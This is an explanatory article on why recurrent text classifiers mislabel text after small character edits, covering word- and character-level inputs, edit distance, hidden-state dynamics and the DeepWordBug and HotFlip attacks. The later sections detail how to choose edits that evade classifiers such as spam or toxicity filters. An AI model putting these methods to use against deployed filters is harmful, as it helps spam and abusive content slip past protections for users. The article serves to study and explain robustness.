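# How recurrent neural networks for text classification fail under character-level changes

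## What is a recurrent text classifier, and what counts as a small character change?

Text classification is the task of giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter uses two labels, a sentiment classifier uses "positive" and "negative", and a news sorter uses a dozen or so topics. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes the text one word or one character at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. The final summary determines the label. RNNs were the usual choice for text until large pre-trained language models arrived around 2018.

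Small spelling changes can make recurrent text classifiers mislabel text. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) changed a few characters in a review that a recurrent network had correctly labelled as positive, and the network then labelled it as negative. A person would take the altered version for the same review with typos. Most experiments on this weakness date from 2016 to 2022.

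### From text to label

Suppose a text consists of $n$ pieces, and each piece is already a vector (a list of numbers), $x_1$ to $x_n$. The running summary after piece $t$ is the hidden state $h_t$, and the whole idea of recurrence fits in one line:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $f$ stays the same at every step, so the same network can handle a text of any length. The starting value $h_0$ is usually all zeros. In the most basic version, which *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives as background, the update is $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + x_t)$. Here $W$ is a matrix learned in training, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Everything the network retains about the text so far has to fit into $h_t$, a list of numbers whose size is fixed.

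Training works backwards from the error at the end to calculate how each earlier step contributed to it. This signal, the gradient, passes through $W$ repeatedly and tends to shrink towards zero or blow up over many steps, so the network learns little from words far from the end. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces this problem by adding a second list of numbers, the cell state, and gates. A gate is a set of multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The input gate scales what enters the cell state, the forget gate (a later addition) scales what stays in it, and the output gate scales what passes from it into the hidden state. When the forget multipliers are close to 1, old content passes through many steps almost unchanged. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a related design with no output gate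 and fewer parameters.

LSTMs are designed to retain information over long sequences, but reports differ on how far back their memory reaches in practice. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review of influential papers, credits the original LSTM with bridging gaps of more than 1,000 steps. *Convolutions Are All You Need (For Classifying Character Sequences)* (Wood-Doughty, Andrews and Dredze, 2018) cites experiments on language in which LSTMs failed to learn long-range dependencies.

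Many classifiers add a second recurrent layer that reads the text backwards, so that the words at both ends of the text are close to one of the two final states. In the word-level network of Gao and colleagues, each direction ends in a hidden state of 100 numbers, and the two together form a vector of 200. In their tests on unaltered text, adding the second direction raised accuracy by two points on one news dataset and changed it by about half a point or less on the other seven. *GuardSec* (2026), however, cites work on phishing emails in which two-directional networks consistently performed better.

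What remains is to turn the final vector, call it $h$, into a label. A last layer computes one score per label, $z = Vh + b$, where $V$ and $b$ again come from training, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a score of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the classifier outputs the label "positive". An edit to the text may change these numbers a lot, but the label changes only if another class gets the highest score.

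### "Beautiful" in three input formats

We have not yet said where the vectors $x_t$ come from. Their source matters a great deal for misspellings, as "beautiful" and its misspelling "beuatiful" show.

A word-level model has a finite dictionary with one learned vector per word. *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy* (2025), for example, gives its recurrent networks a dictionary of 10,000 words, with 300 numbers for each. "Beautiful" has an entry, but "beuatiful" almost certainly doesn't. Every missing word gets the vector of one extra entry, the unknown token (UNK), so the network receives the same input for "beuatiful", "terrrible" and a rare surname. Nearly any edit to a longish word turns it into UNK. Gao and colleagues point out that seven letters allow about 8 billion combinations, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words.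 An edit to a short word can instead produce another word in the dictionary, as when "form" becomes "from".

A character-level model has a vector for each character instead, so it accepts any spelling. It represents "beautiful" as nine vectors and "beuatiful" as the same nine with the third and fourth swapped. Some models run the recurrent network over every character in the text. Others use a small network to build a vector for each word from its letters, then run the recurrent network over those word vectors.

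Reading text character by character produces long sequences. The Yelp reviews that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used average 613 characters, and their character-level recurrent networks performed poorly even on unaltered text. Their GRU reached 57.9% accuracy on single sentences from film reviews with two possible labels, not far above guessing. A simple model that only counts short character strings reached 79.8%, and the best earlier result they cite, from a word-level LSTM, was 83.1%. They suspect that sentiment tasks depend heavily on specific words, which a character-level model first has to pick out from the surrounding letters.

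This is also their argument for combining the two kinds of input. If the dictionary vector is joined to a vector built from the word's characters, a misspelling makes the dictionary vector useless, but the character vector still carries some information about the word.

| Input format | What the network receives for "beautiful" | What it receives for "beuatiful" |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | the word's own vector | the vector of the unknown token |
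| Character-level | nine character vectors | the same nine, two of them exchanged |
| Joined | the word's own vector, plus one built from its characters | the unknown token's vector, plus one built from the reordered characters |

### Edits and edit distance

Experiments mostly use four kinds of small character edits. An insertion turns "beautiful" into "beauttiful", a deletion into "beutiful", a substitution into "beaotiful", and a swap of two neighbouring letters into "beuatiful".

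To say how far apart two strings are, they use edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. It has a simple recursive definition. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $a$ and the first $j$ characters of string $b$. Then $D(i,0) = i$, $D(0,j) = j$, and otherwise

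$$D(i,j) = \min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j]\,\}$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution (or no change).

Levenshtein distance allows only insertions, deletions and substitutions, so swapping two neighbouring characters counts as two edits. For example, "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful" through two substitutions, or by deleting the "a" and inserting it again after the "u". No single edit is enough, because the two words have the same length and differ in two places. A variant, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a swap of neighbours as one edit, so readers have to check which measure a paper uses. Gao and colleagues count a swap as two edits, so a limit of 30 edits allows 30 substitutions but only 15 swaps. In their comparison, swaps did less damage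 than the other edits at the same limit.

With a distance in hand, one can state what an attacker is after. Write $F(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to text $x$, $y$ for the correct label and $k$ for the edit budget, the largest number of edits allowed in one text. The attacker starts from a text with $F(x) = y$ and looks for an altered text $x'$ such that

$$d(x,x') \le k \quad\text{and}\quad F(x') \neq y,$$

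while $y$ is still the correct label for $x'$. Edit distance is no help with that last condition. Changing "not funny" to "now funny" takes one substitution, and a sentiment classifier that changes its output has then done the right thing. Researchers generally rely on the fact that people read past a few typos, and some have tested whether they do.

A small number of edits can also change a large share of a short text. Gao and colleagues allow up to 30 edits per text and, when attacking word-level models, apply each one to a different word. Thirty edits can change about 16% of the words in an average email from their spam dataset (190 words), but nearly three quarters of the words in an average item from their news dataset (about 41 words).

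### Typos, misspellings and attacks

The same four edits can come about in quite different ways, and results for one do not carry over to another.

A program generates random typos by choosing at random which characters to change. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of language models rather than recurrent classifiers, uses two versions. In the first, each character has a fixed probability of being replaced by a random letter, digit or punctuation mark. In the second, the replacement comes from a neighbouring key on the keyboard, which is closer to how people mistype.

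Natural misspellings are those that people actually write, such as "helo" for "hello", or "hellloo" for emphasis (both from Wood-Doughty and colleagues). Many people misspell the same words in the same ways, so if a classifier is trained on social media posts, its training data will contain a good part of these misspellings.

Character changes can also be deliberate. An attacker looks for the words that matter most to the prediction and changes those. Tests with random typos measure roughly the average case, while tests with deliberate edits measure something closer to the worst case, so a classifier can do well on random typos and still fail on deliberate edits.

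An attacker's options depend on their access to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate the characters or words to which the output is most sensitive. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Gao and colleagues consider this case more realistic because companies tend to run classifiers on their own servers. Their example is Google's Perspective, which rates how toxic a comment is. Perspective returns a score that moves a little with each edit, so the attacker can tell which edits help. A service that returns only a label gives the attacker much less information. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also describes a method that doesn't need this feedback, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and hopes that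 the same edits work on the original.

### Measuring the damage

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly, but only 30 after an attacker edits them, its clean accuracy is 90% and its accuracy under attack is 30%.

Accuracy on the 100 texts falls from 90% to 30%, a loss of 60 percentage points and a relative decrease of 67% (60/90). The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attacker finds an edit that changes the prediction. It is also 67%, provided that the ten texts misclassified at the start are still misclassified at the end. If the edits happened to make the classifier label four of those ten correctly, only 26 of the original 90 would still be classified correctly, and the success rate would be 71%. The error rate rises sevenfold, from 10% to 70%. Some studies attack only the texts that the classifier got right to begin with, in which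 case accuracy starts at 100% and ends at 33%.

Papers report the same loss of accuracy in different ways. Wang and colleagues found accuracy, error rate and the before-and-after difference all in use. Gao and colleagues' main figure, a 68% average decrease for a word-level LSTM, is relative to the original accuracy. Relative figures can hide large differences in percentage points. With one of Gao and colleagues' methods, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 24.8% on a news dataset with four labels, and from 62.0% to 16.3% on a set of Amazon reviews with five. The relative decreases are almost equal, at 73% and 74%, but the losses are 66 and 46 percentage points. It also helps to compare accuracy with random guessing, which would score 25% with four equally common labels and 20% with five.

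### Recurrent classifiers in 2026

For ordinary text classification, Transformers have replaced recurrent networks. They relate all parts of a text to one another directly instead of passing a summary from step to step. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a review that now covers methods up to May 2026, compares published and new results. On a standard set of film-review sentences, an LSTM scores 77.3% and one that reads in both directions scores 77.7%. A support vector machine, a much older method, scores 77.4% using only counts of words and short phrases. BERT, the Transformer that started the shift, reaches 86.6%, and its successor DeBERTa reaches 90.0%. Where there are enough labelled examples, the review recommends training a pre-trained language model further on the task over prompting a large generative model.

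LSTMs and GRUs are still used when texts are short, hardware is limited or a study needs a baseline. *Benchmarking PyCaret AutoML Against BiLSTM for Fine-Grained Emotion Classification* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM on 20 emotions after about six minutes of training, and a support vector machine scored within one percentage point of that. Recurrence has also had a revival. Mishra and colleagues describe production language models that alternate newer recurrent layers with Transformer-style attention, although plain LSTMs and GRUs do markedly worse than either at language modelling.

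Recurrent classifiers are still used to detect malicious web addresses, which are short strings that often contain no words. Malware generates thousands of domain names to reach the servers that control it, and LSTMs that read these names character by character have been a standard detector. *Command & Control (C2) Traffic Detection Via Algorithm Generated Domain (Dga) Classification* (2025) uses an LSTM and leaves Transformers to future work. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) uses a Transformer. It seeks a more robust detector because attackers, who choose every character in these names, keep changing how the names look to evade filters.

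## Why can one changed character alter the prediction?

A typo changes one or more input vectors, which changes the hidden state. Each later step then weakens, preserves or amplifies that change. The last state determines the label, so the damage depends on how far the input vectors move and how much of the resulting change remains in that state. How far the vectors move depends mostly on the input format.

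### An informative word becomes unknown

If "beautiful" is misspelled as "beuatiful" in a review, a word-level model replaces it with the unknown token and loses the word that best indicated a positive review. Gao and colleagues built their attack, DeepWordBug, on this weakness. It ranks the words of a text by their importance to the prediction and misspells the highest-ranked ones.

If this explanation is right, how the attacker misspells a word should hardly matter. Gao and colleagues tested this on an LSTM that sorts items from the AG's News dataset into four topics and labels 88.5% of the unaltered items correctly. With up to 30 edits per item, accuracy fell to 14.8% with swaps, 14.1% with deletions, and 12.3% with either substitutions or insertions. Changing two letters per word instead of one made little difference (11.9% for substitutions, 14.3% for deletions). Almost all of these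 misspellings give the network the same input, with the unknown token in the same places.

These accuracies are well below the 25% that random guessing would give. The attacker removes the words that support the correct topic, and the remaining words often support a different one. If the edits only removed information, we would expect accuracy to level off near 25%.

A bigger dictionary doesn't help much, at least in the range Gao and colleagues tried. They trained four word-level LSTMs with dictionaries of 5,000 to 20,000 words, and the same attack did nearly the same damage to all four. They found the same pattern on all eight of their datasets. This makes sense because the extra entries are mostly rarer words spelled correctly, so misspellings like "beuatiful" are still missing from the dictionary.

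Larger dictionaries also have a drawback, because more typos produce another valid word. *A note on undetected typing errors* recommends small, topic-specific word lists for spelling programs for this reason. In a classifier, such a typo gives the network the wrong word's vector, which could do more harm than the unknown token.

Which word is lost matters a great deal. In *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016) replaced random words in film-review sentences with the same special symbol. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.4% with 10% of the words replaced, and to 76.5% with 30% replaced. The classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the text and has no hidden state, so the exact figures may not hold for an LSTM.

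Gao and colleagues also misspelled randomly chosen words in the input to an LSTM. The average relative loss was 7%, compared with 68% when they chose words by their best method. On AG's News, random misspellings lowered accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while well-chosen ones lowered it to 21.3%. The 89.3% is hard to believe, because an average item has about 41 words, so any two sets of 30 words from it share at least 19. Perhaps the random edits changed fewer words than the budget of 30 allowed.

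### The unknown token has an effect of its own

The unknown token has a learned vector, like any other vocabulary entry, and that vector reflects the texts in which unknown words occurred during training. In the spam dataset of Gao and colleagues, 70% of the unknown tokens occur in spam. A misspelling in an ordinary email therefore removes a word and adds a little evidence for "spam". In one of their tests, the attack cut accuracy to 20% on negative examples but only to 60% on positive ones, and they suggest that this bias may be the reason.

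In one of their examples, the attack instead lowered a loan advertisement's spam score from 1.00 to 0.14 by misspelling "news" and "thousands". The original message had received its high score even though a stray space in "ref inance" had already turned half of that word into an unknown token. Losing two typical spam words apparently outweighed whatever the two new unknown tokens added to the score.

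Unknown tokens can lower accuracy even when no informative word disappears. *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms to Practical Input* (2022) reports an experiment that replaced function words such as "the" and "of" with unknown tokens and left the rest of each text unchanged. LSTMs and convolutional networks tolerated a few unknown tokens, but their accuracy dropped significantly when there were many. The drop was larger when the word vectors stayed fixed during training. The missing word is therefore probably the main problem when a text has a single typo, but in a text full of typos the unknown tokens themselves may add to the damage.

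### A misspelling lands near another word

A character-level model avoids the unknown token, but its vector for "beuatiful" is not always close to its vector for "beautiful".

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) examines a classifier that computes a vector for each word from its letters and passes these vectors to a two-layer LSTM. To compute the vector, 1,000 filters, each six characters wide, slide along the word and respond to particular letter patterns. A changed letter falls within up to six of a filter's positions, which in a short word is most or all of them. A single edit can therefore change much of the word's vector.

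In some news items, changing a single character, chosen using the network's gradients, was enough to change the predicted label. An item about the South African township of Soweto mentioned "a mood of optimism", and the network labelled it "World" with a probability of 57%. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", the network labelled the item "Sci/Tech" with a probability of 95%. In another item, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" changed the label from "World" at 75% to "Business" at 94%. In both cases the network was not very confident before the change.

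To see what such edits do to the word vectors, Ebrahimi and colleagues listed the dictionary words whose vectors lie closest to that of the misspelled word, as measured by the angle between them:

| Original word | After one edit | Closest dictionary words |
|---|---|---|
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |
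| ships | hips | dips, hops, lips, hits |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

The neighbours are mostly spelled like the misspelling, and their meaning is often unrelated to the original word. "Actr" is a milder case, since its neighbours still relate to acting. "Hips" is unusual because a human reader would also take it for a different word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that character-level models are more fragile than word-level models because they have a vector for every possible string. This fills their vector space more densely, so a small edit can more easily move a word's vector close to that of another word.

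This is plausible, but their evidence is qualitative, as they say themselves. They did not measure density or compare distances with those in a word-level model. They also picked examples in which the original word is not among the five nearest neighbours, so we can't tell from the table how often this happens. They took the vectors before the LSTM processes them, so we also don't know what the LSTM then does with "loral".

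A recurrent network that takes characters as input has no separate word vectors to compare. A substitution changes the input at one step, and an insertion or deletion also makes the sequence one step longer or shorter. Unless the hidden state recovers within the few remaining letters of the word, the disturbance carries over into the following words. The disturbance also has to pass through many more steps than in a word-level network.

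### From the changed input to the last state

Whatever the input format, the change enters the network as a different vector $x_t$ at some step $t$. It can reach the last state $h_n$ only by way of the states in between, because $x_t$ influences $h_t$, $h_t$ influences $h_{t+1}$, and so on. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the last state to $x_t$ is therefore a product with one factor per step:

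$$\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_{n-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Each factor is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much every number in the new state changes per unit of change in every number of the old one. For the basic network $h_j = \tanh(W h_{j-1} + x_j)$ it is

$$\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_j^2)\, W.$$

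The matrix $W$ can stretch or shrink the disturbance, while the terms $1 - h_j^2$, which are the slopes of the tanh function, can only shrink it. Where a state is close to 1 or −1, the tanh curve is nearly flat, so little of the disturbance remains.

The same product of Jacobians makes gradients vanish or explode in training. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the Jacobians govern both the forward spread of a disturbance and the backward flow of the gradient. A network that learns little from distant words is therefore insensitive to typos in them.

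A small invented example shows the product at work. Let the hidden state be a single number, with

$$h_t = \tanh(0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

and let the label be "positive" if the last state is above 0. The text is "The beautiful film drags". "The" and "film" have an input of 0, "beautiful" has 1.0 and "drags" has −0.5. The unknown token also has an input of 0.

| Step | Word | Original input | Original state | Input after the typo | State after the typo |
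|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | beautiful / beuatiful | 1.0 | 0.762 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | film | 0 | 0.595 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | drags | −0.5 | 0.036 | −0.5 | −0.462 |

The network's last state for the original text is just above zero, so the label is "positive". After the typo, nothing offsets "drags", so the last state is −0.462 and the label changes.

The derivative of the last state with respect to the changed input is the product of $1 - 0.762^2 = 0.420$ from step 2, $0.9 \times (1 - 0.595^2) = 0.581$ from step 3, and 0.899 from step 4, which is about 0.22. The typo lowers the input by 1.0, so by this estimate the last state should fall by about 0.22, but it falls by 0.50, more than twice as much.

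The estimate is too low because the derivative is the slope at the original input, where the tanh curve has flattened out. The curve gets steeper as the input moves from 1.0 back towards 0. Here the estimate would still have given the right label, since $0.036 - 0.22$ is negative. It would have given the wrong label if "drags" had an input of −0.3. The original state would then be 0.231 and the estimated state after the typo 0.023, which is still positive, but the true state would be −0.291.

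A typo causes a large jump from one word vector to another, but a gradient reliably predicts only the effect of small changes. This may help explain a result from Gao and colleagues. On a dataset of encyclopedia entries with 14 labels, misspelling the words with the largest gradients reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 98.7% to 74.4%. When they instead replaced each word in turn with the unknown token and misspelled the words whose replacement changed the output most, accuracy fell to 28.8%.

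### When the effect fades, persists or grows

In the four-word example, each step multiplies a disturbance by at most 0.9, so at most 35% of it is left after ten more words and about 0.5% after fifty. The useful signal fades in the same way. With one more neutral word between "beautiful" and "drags", the state would have faded to 0.490 before the last step, and the network would have classified even the correctly spelled text as negative.

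*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that the effect of an early input must shrink exponentially if the largest possible stretch by $W$, multiplied by the steepest slope of the squashing function, is below 1. The steepest slope is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid function, another common choice. (The paper states the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but its proof relies on the largest stretch, which can be greater.) If the product is above 1, the effect may grow, but flat parts of the squashing function can still suppress it.

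The effect of a changed character persists over many steps if the factor multiplying it at each step is close to 1, and an LSTM's cell state is designed to allow this. Along the direct path through the cell state, the factor is the forget gate's value. At 0.99, 37% of a disturbance remains after 100 steps, while at 0.9 almost none does. A gate that preserves the information in "beautiful" over a long review will preserve the effect of its misspelling just as well. The edit can also change the gates at later steps, which this calculation doesn't include.

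Growth is easiest to see if we replace 0.9 in the example with 2. With neutral inputs, the state then settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on which side of zero it starts. States of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost identical, but after ten neutral words they become 0.956 and −0.956. Pascanu and colleagues describe this using basins of attraction, which are regions of states from which the network moves to the same end point. Near the border between two basins, a tiny change can determine which end point the state reaches. They also note that certain input patterns can push the state out of its basin. If a typo destroys such a pattern, the state stays in its basin.

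Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived an upper bound on how far apart the states for an original and a disturbed input can move. The bound depends exponentially on the sensitivity to the previous state, but only linearly on the sensitivity to the input. They conclude that the recurrent weights matter more than the input weights. The actual distance between the states may be smaller than the bound, and they describe such estimates as usually conservative.

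### What trained text classifiers do

Few studies have directly measured whether the effect of a character edit fades, persists or grows as it spreads through the hidden states of a trained LSTM or GRU text classifier. The closest studies are of whole words, which is good enough for a word-level model because a typo there amounts to replacing one word with the unknown token.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network on film and Yelp reviews. They searched for fixed points, which are hidden states that barely change when the input is zero. In almost every network, these points lay along a line from "negative" to "positive". Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards the positive end and words like "horrible" towards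 the negative end, while neutral words hardly moved it. They conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words.

Near a fixed point, a linear formula approximates the network. A word with vector $x$ that stands $k$ steps before the end adds $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x$ to the last state, where the two matrices are the Jacobians with respect to the previous state and the input. Since these contributions add up, a typo that turns word $w$ into the unknown token changes the last state by about

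$$\Delta h_n \approx (J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}}\,(x_{\text{UNK}} - x_w).$$

How much of the change in the hidden state survives depends on its direction. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, a change along the slowest-fading direction took about 1,000 words to shrink to 37% of its original size (its time constant). Changes along the next two directions took about 100 words, and those along the others took less. At these rates, by the end of an average review of 175 words, a typo in the first word would still have 84% of its effect along the slowest direction and 17% along the next two.

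A change to the network's state fades most slowly along the line from "negative" to "positive", so the part that affects the label lasts. The position of the misspelled word in the review also has little effect.

Topic classifiers behave in much the same way. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that the hidden states of a network with three news topics fill a flat, roughly triangular region with one topic at each corner. "Football" moves the state substantially towards "Sports", while most other words barely move it. Only two directions, both within the triangle, preserve information over a whole document. Disturbances in other directions fade within a few words. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still starts from this account of recurrent classifiers.

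Both studies found almost only stable directions, in which disturbances shrink or stay about the same. So when a typo changes the label, the usual reason is probably that the network fails to register an important word and nothing later makes up for it, rather than that the disturbance grows exponentially. If a review has three positive words and two negative ones of similar strength, losing one positive word produces a tie. If it had twenty positive words, a tie would take many more typos. This fits the two single-character examples from Ebrahimi and colleagues, where the original labels had probabilities of only 57% and 75%.

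Counting can't fully explain the predictions, because these networks also handle negation to some extent. Aitken and colleagues describe a follow-up study by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) in which words like "not" moved the state into a separate set of directions and so changed the effect of the words that followed. Misspelling "not" might therefore remove one word from the count and also cause a following "good" to push the state the wrong way.

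The linear formula is also too rough to predict whether a particular typo will change the label. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that its prediction of the next state is off by around 10% at each step and that the errors build up over a text. When they used the linear version of the LSTM as a classifier, it was much less accurate than the original LSTM.

A direct test would be to run the correct and the misspelled text through the same network and record the distance between the two hidden states after every word. Deka and colleagues similarly plotted original and disturbed states for a GRU that distinguishes slow waves from fast ones and has two numbers in its hidden state. However, they disturbed the signal slightly at every step, whereas a typo in a word-level model makes a large change at a single step.

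## How do researchers find the edits that do the most damage?

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues replaced whole words in film reviews until an LSTM mislabelled all 2,000 reviews in its training set. This took about 9 word replacements per review, and the average review had 71 words. One altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which no longer reads as English. Character edits make this problem easier to avoid, because a reader can still recognise "beuatiful" as "beautiful", and the attacker doesn't need to find another word that fits the sentence.

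The attacker still has to decide which characters to change. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) count the possible single edits by imagining an empty slot before the first character and after every character. Filling a slot is an insertion, emptying a character's place is a deletion, and exchanging a character is a substitution. A text of $L$ characters has $2L+1$ places, and each can hold any of the alphabet's $|V|$ symbols or nothing, so there are at most $(2L+1)(|V|+1)$ single edits. For a text of 600 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, that is about 85,000, which a computer can try one by one. But there are about $10^{21}$ ways to substitute five characters in the same text, which is too many to try.

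*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Practical attacks therefore use edits that do a lot of damage, but not necessarily the most.

### DeepWordBug ranks the words first

DeepWordBug, the black-box attack by Gao and colleagues, misspells words in order of importance until it reaches the limit on edits. It can measure importance with any of four scores.

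Write $P(\cdot)$ for the score that the classifier gives to the label it predicted for the original text. The replace-one score is the drop in $P$ when the unknown token takes the place of word $x_i$:

$$\text{R1S}(x_i) = P(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n) - P(x_1,\dots,\text{UNK},\dots,x_n)$$

The temporal head score compares the text up to and including the word with the text that stops just before it. The temporal tail score does the same for the rest of the text, from the word to the end:

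$$\text{THS}(x_i) = P(x_1,\dots,x_i) - P(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

$$\text{TTS}(x_i) = P(x_i,\dots,x_n) - P(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

The combined score is $\text{THS}(x_i) + \lambda\,\text{TTS}(x_i)$, where the attacker chooses the weight $\lambda$.

The head score is easy to compute for a network that reads in order. The network computes a state $h_i$ after each word, and $h_i$ is the final state it would have if the text ended there. Applying the last layer to each state therefore gives all the head scores in a single pass. This requires access to the hidden states, so an attacker who can only submit texts has to submit each shortened text separately. The shortcut also fails for a network that reads in both directions, because the backward layer starts from a different word each time the text gets longer.

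The four-word network from the previous section, which reads "The beautiful film drags", is small enough to rank by hand. Using its last state as the score for "positive", and $\lambda = 1$, we get:

| Word | Replace-one | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| beautiful | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| film | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |
| drags | −0.45 | −0.56 | −0.46 | −1.02 |

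For "beautiful", the head score is 0.76 because the state rises from 0 to 0.76 when the network reads the word. The tail score is 0.50 because the state ends at 0.04 for "beautiful film drags" and at −0.46 for "film drags". "Beautiful", the word whose misspelling changed the label in the previous section, ranks first on all four scores.

The scores can disagree in longer texts. The head score measures a word's effect at the moment the network reads it. If fifty neutral words followed "beautiful", its head score would still be 0.76, even though almost none of its effect would remain by the end of the text. The neutral word "film" scores −0.17 because the state also fades a little while the network reads it. The tail score leaves out everything before the word, so it can count the "good" in "not good" as evidence for a positive label.

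On eight datasets, edits chosen by the head score did the least damage to a word-level LSTM, with an average relative loss of accuracy of 44%. The loss was 63% with the replace-one score, 64% with the combined score and 68% with the tail score. On a convolutional network that reads characters, the head score did no better than random choice (both 11%), while the replace-one score led to a 49% loss. Perhaps adding one more character to the end of a shortened text changes the prediction too little to show how much that character matters.

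DeepWordBug needs few queries. Ranking the words in a 100-word text with the replace-one score takes 101, and misspelling them takes none. But it computes the scores only once, on the original text, and keeps editing until it has made all the edits it is allowed, even if the label has already changed. In the example, also misspelling "drags" would raise the state from −0.46 back to 0. With 30 edits allowed for news items of about 41 words, the attack probably wastes some edits this way.

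### HotFlip scores every substitution from one gradient

HotFlip, the white-box attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, also has to choose the new character, because different misspellings give a character-level model different inputs. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible substitution at once.

Represent the character at position $j$ as a list $x_j$ with one entry per symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the actual character is 1 and all others are 0. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss, which is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Changing character $a$ to character $b$ lowers the entry for $a$ by 1 and raises the entry for $b$ by 1. To estimate the change in the loss, multiply each entry's change by the corresponding partial derivative and add the results:

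$$\ell(x') - \ell(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j^{(a)}}$$

Suppose the derivatives at the last letter of "mood" are −0.2 for "d", 0.9 for "P" and 0.3 for "n". Changing "d" to "P" scores 1.1, and changing it to "n" scores 0.5. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivatives for all positions and all symbols, including symbols that don't occur in the text. HotFlip picks the substitution with the highest score.

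Insertions and deletions shift the rest of the word, so HotFlip treats them as chains of substitutions. To turn "past" into "pas!t", it replaces "t" with "!" and the blank that follows with "t". To turn "actor" into "actr", it replaces "o" with "r" and the final "r" with a blank. The edit's score is the sum of the scores of its substitutions. Longer chains tend to produce larger sums, so HotFlip divides the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of substitutions. The divisor is 1.4 for a plain substitution, 2 for "pas!t" and 3.7 for "owered" (from "lowered"), where all seven positions change.

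For several edits, the simplest approach is greedy search, which makes the best edit, recomputes the gradient and repeats. It can miss edits that do little alone but a lot together. Beam search keeps the $b$ best altered texts at every step instead of one. It computes a gradient for each of them, scores all their possible next edits, and keeps the $b$ sequences with the highest totals. For three edits $c_1, c_2, c_3$, the total is

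$$\frac{\partial \ell(x_0)}{\partial c_1} + \frac{\partial \ell(x_1)}{\partial c_2} + \frac{\partial \ell(x_2)}{\partial c_3},$$

where $x_0$ is the original text and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the texts after one and two edits.

With a beam of width $b$ and a budget of $r$ edits, this search takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Running the classifier on every candidate would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the text's length in characters and $|V|$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet. For a beam of 10, 5 edits, 600 characters and 70 symbols, the search takes about 50 passes in each direction, while running every candidate would take about 2.1 million forward passes, or 35 minutes per text at a thousand passes per second.

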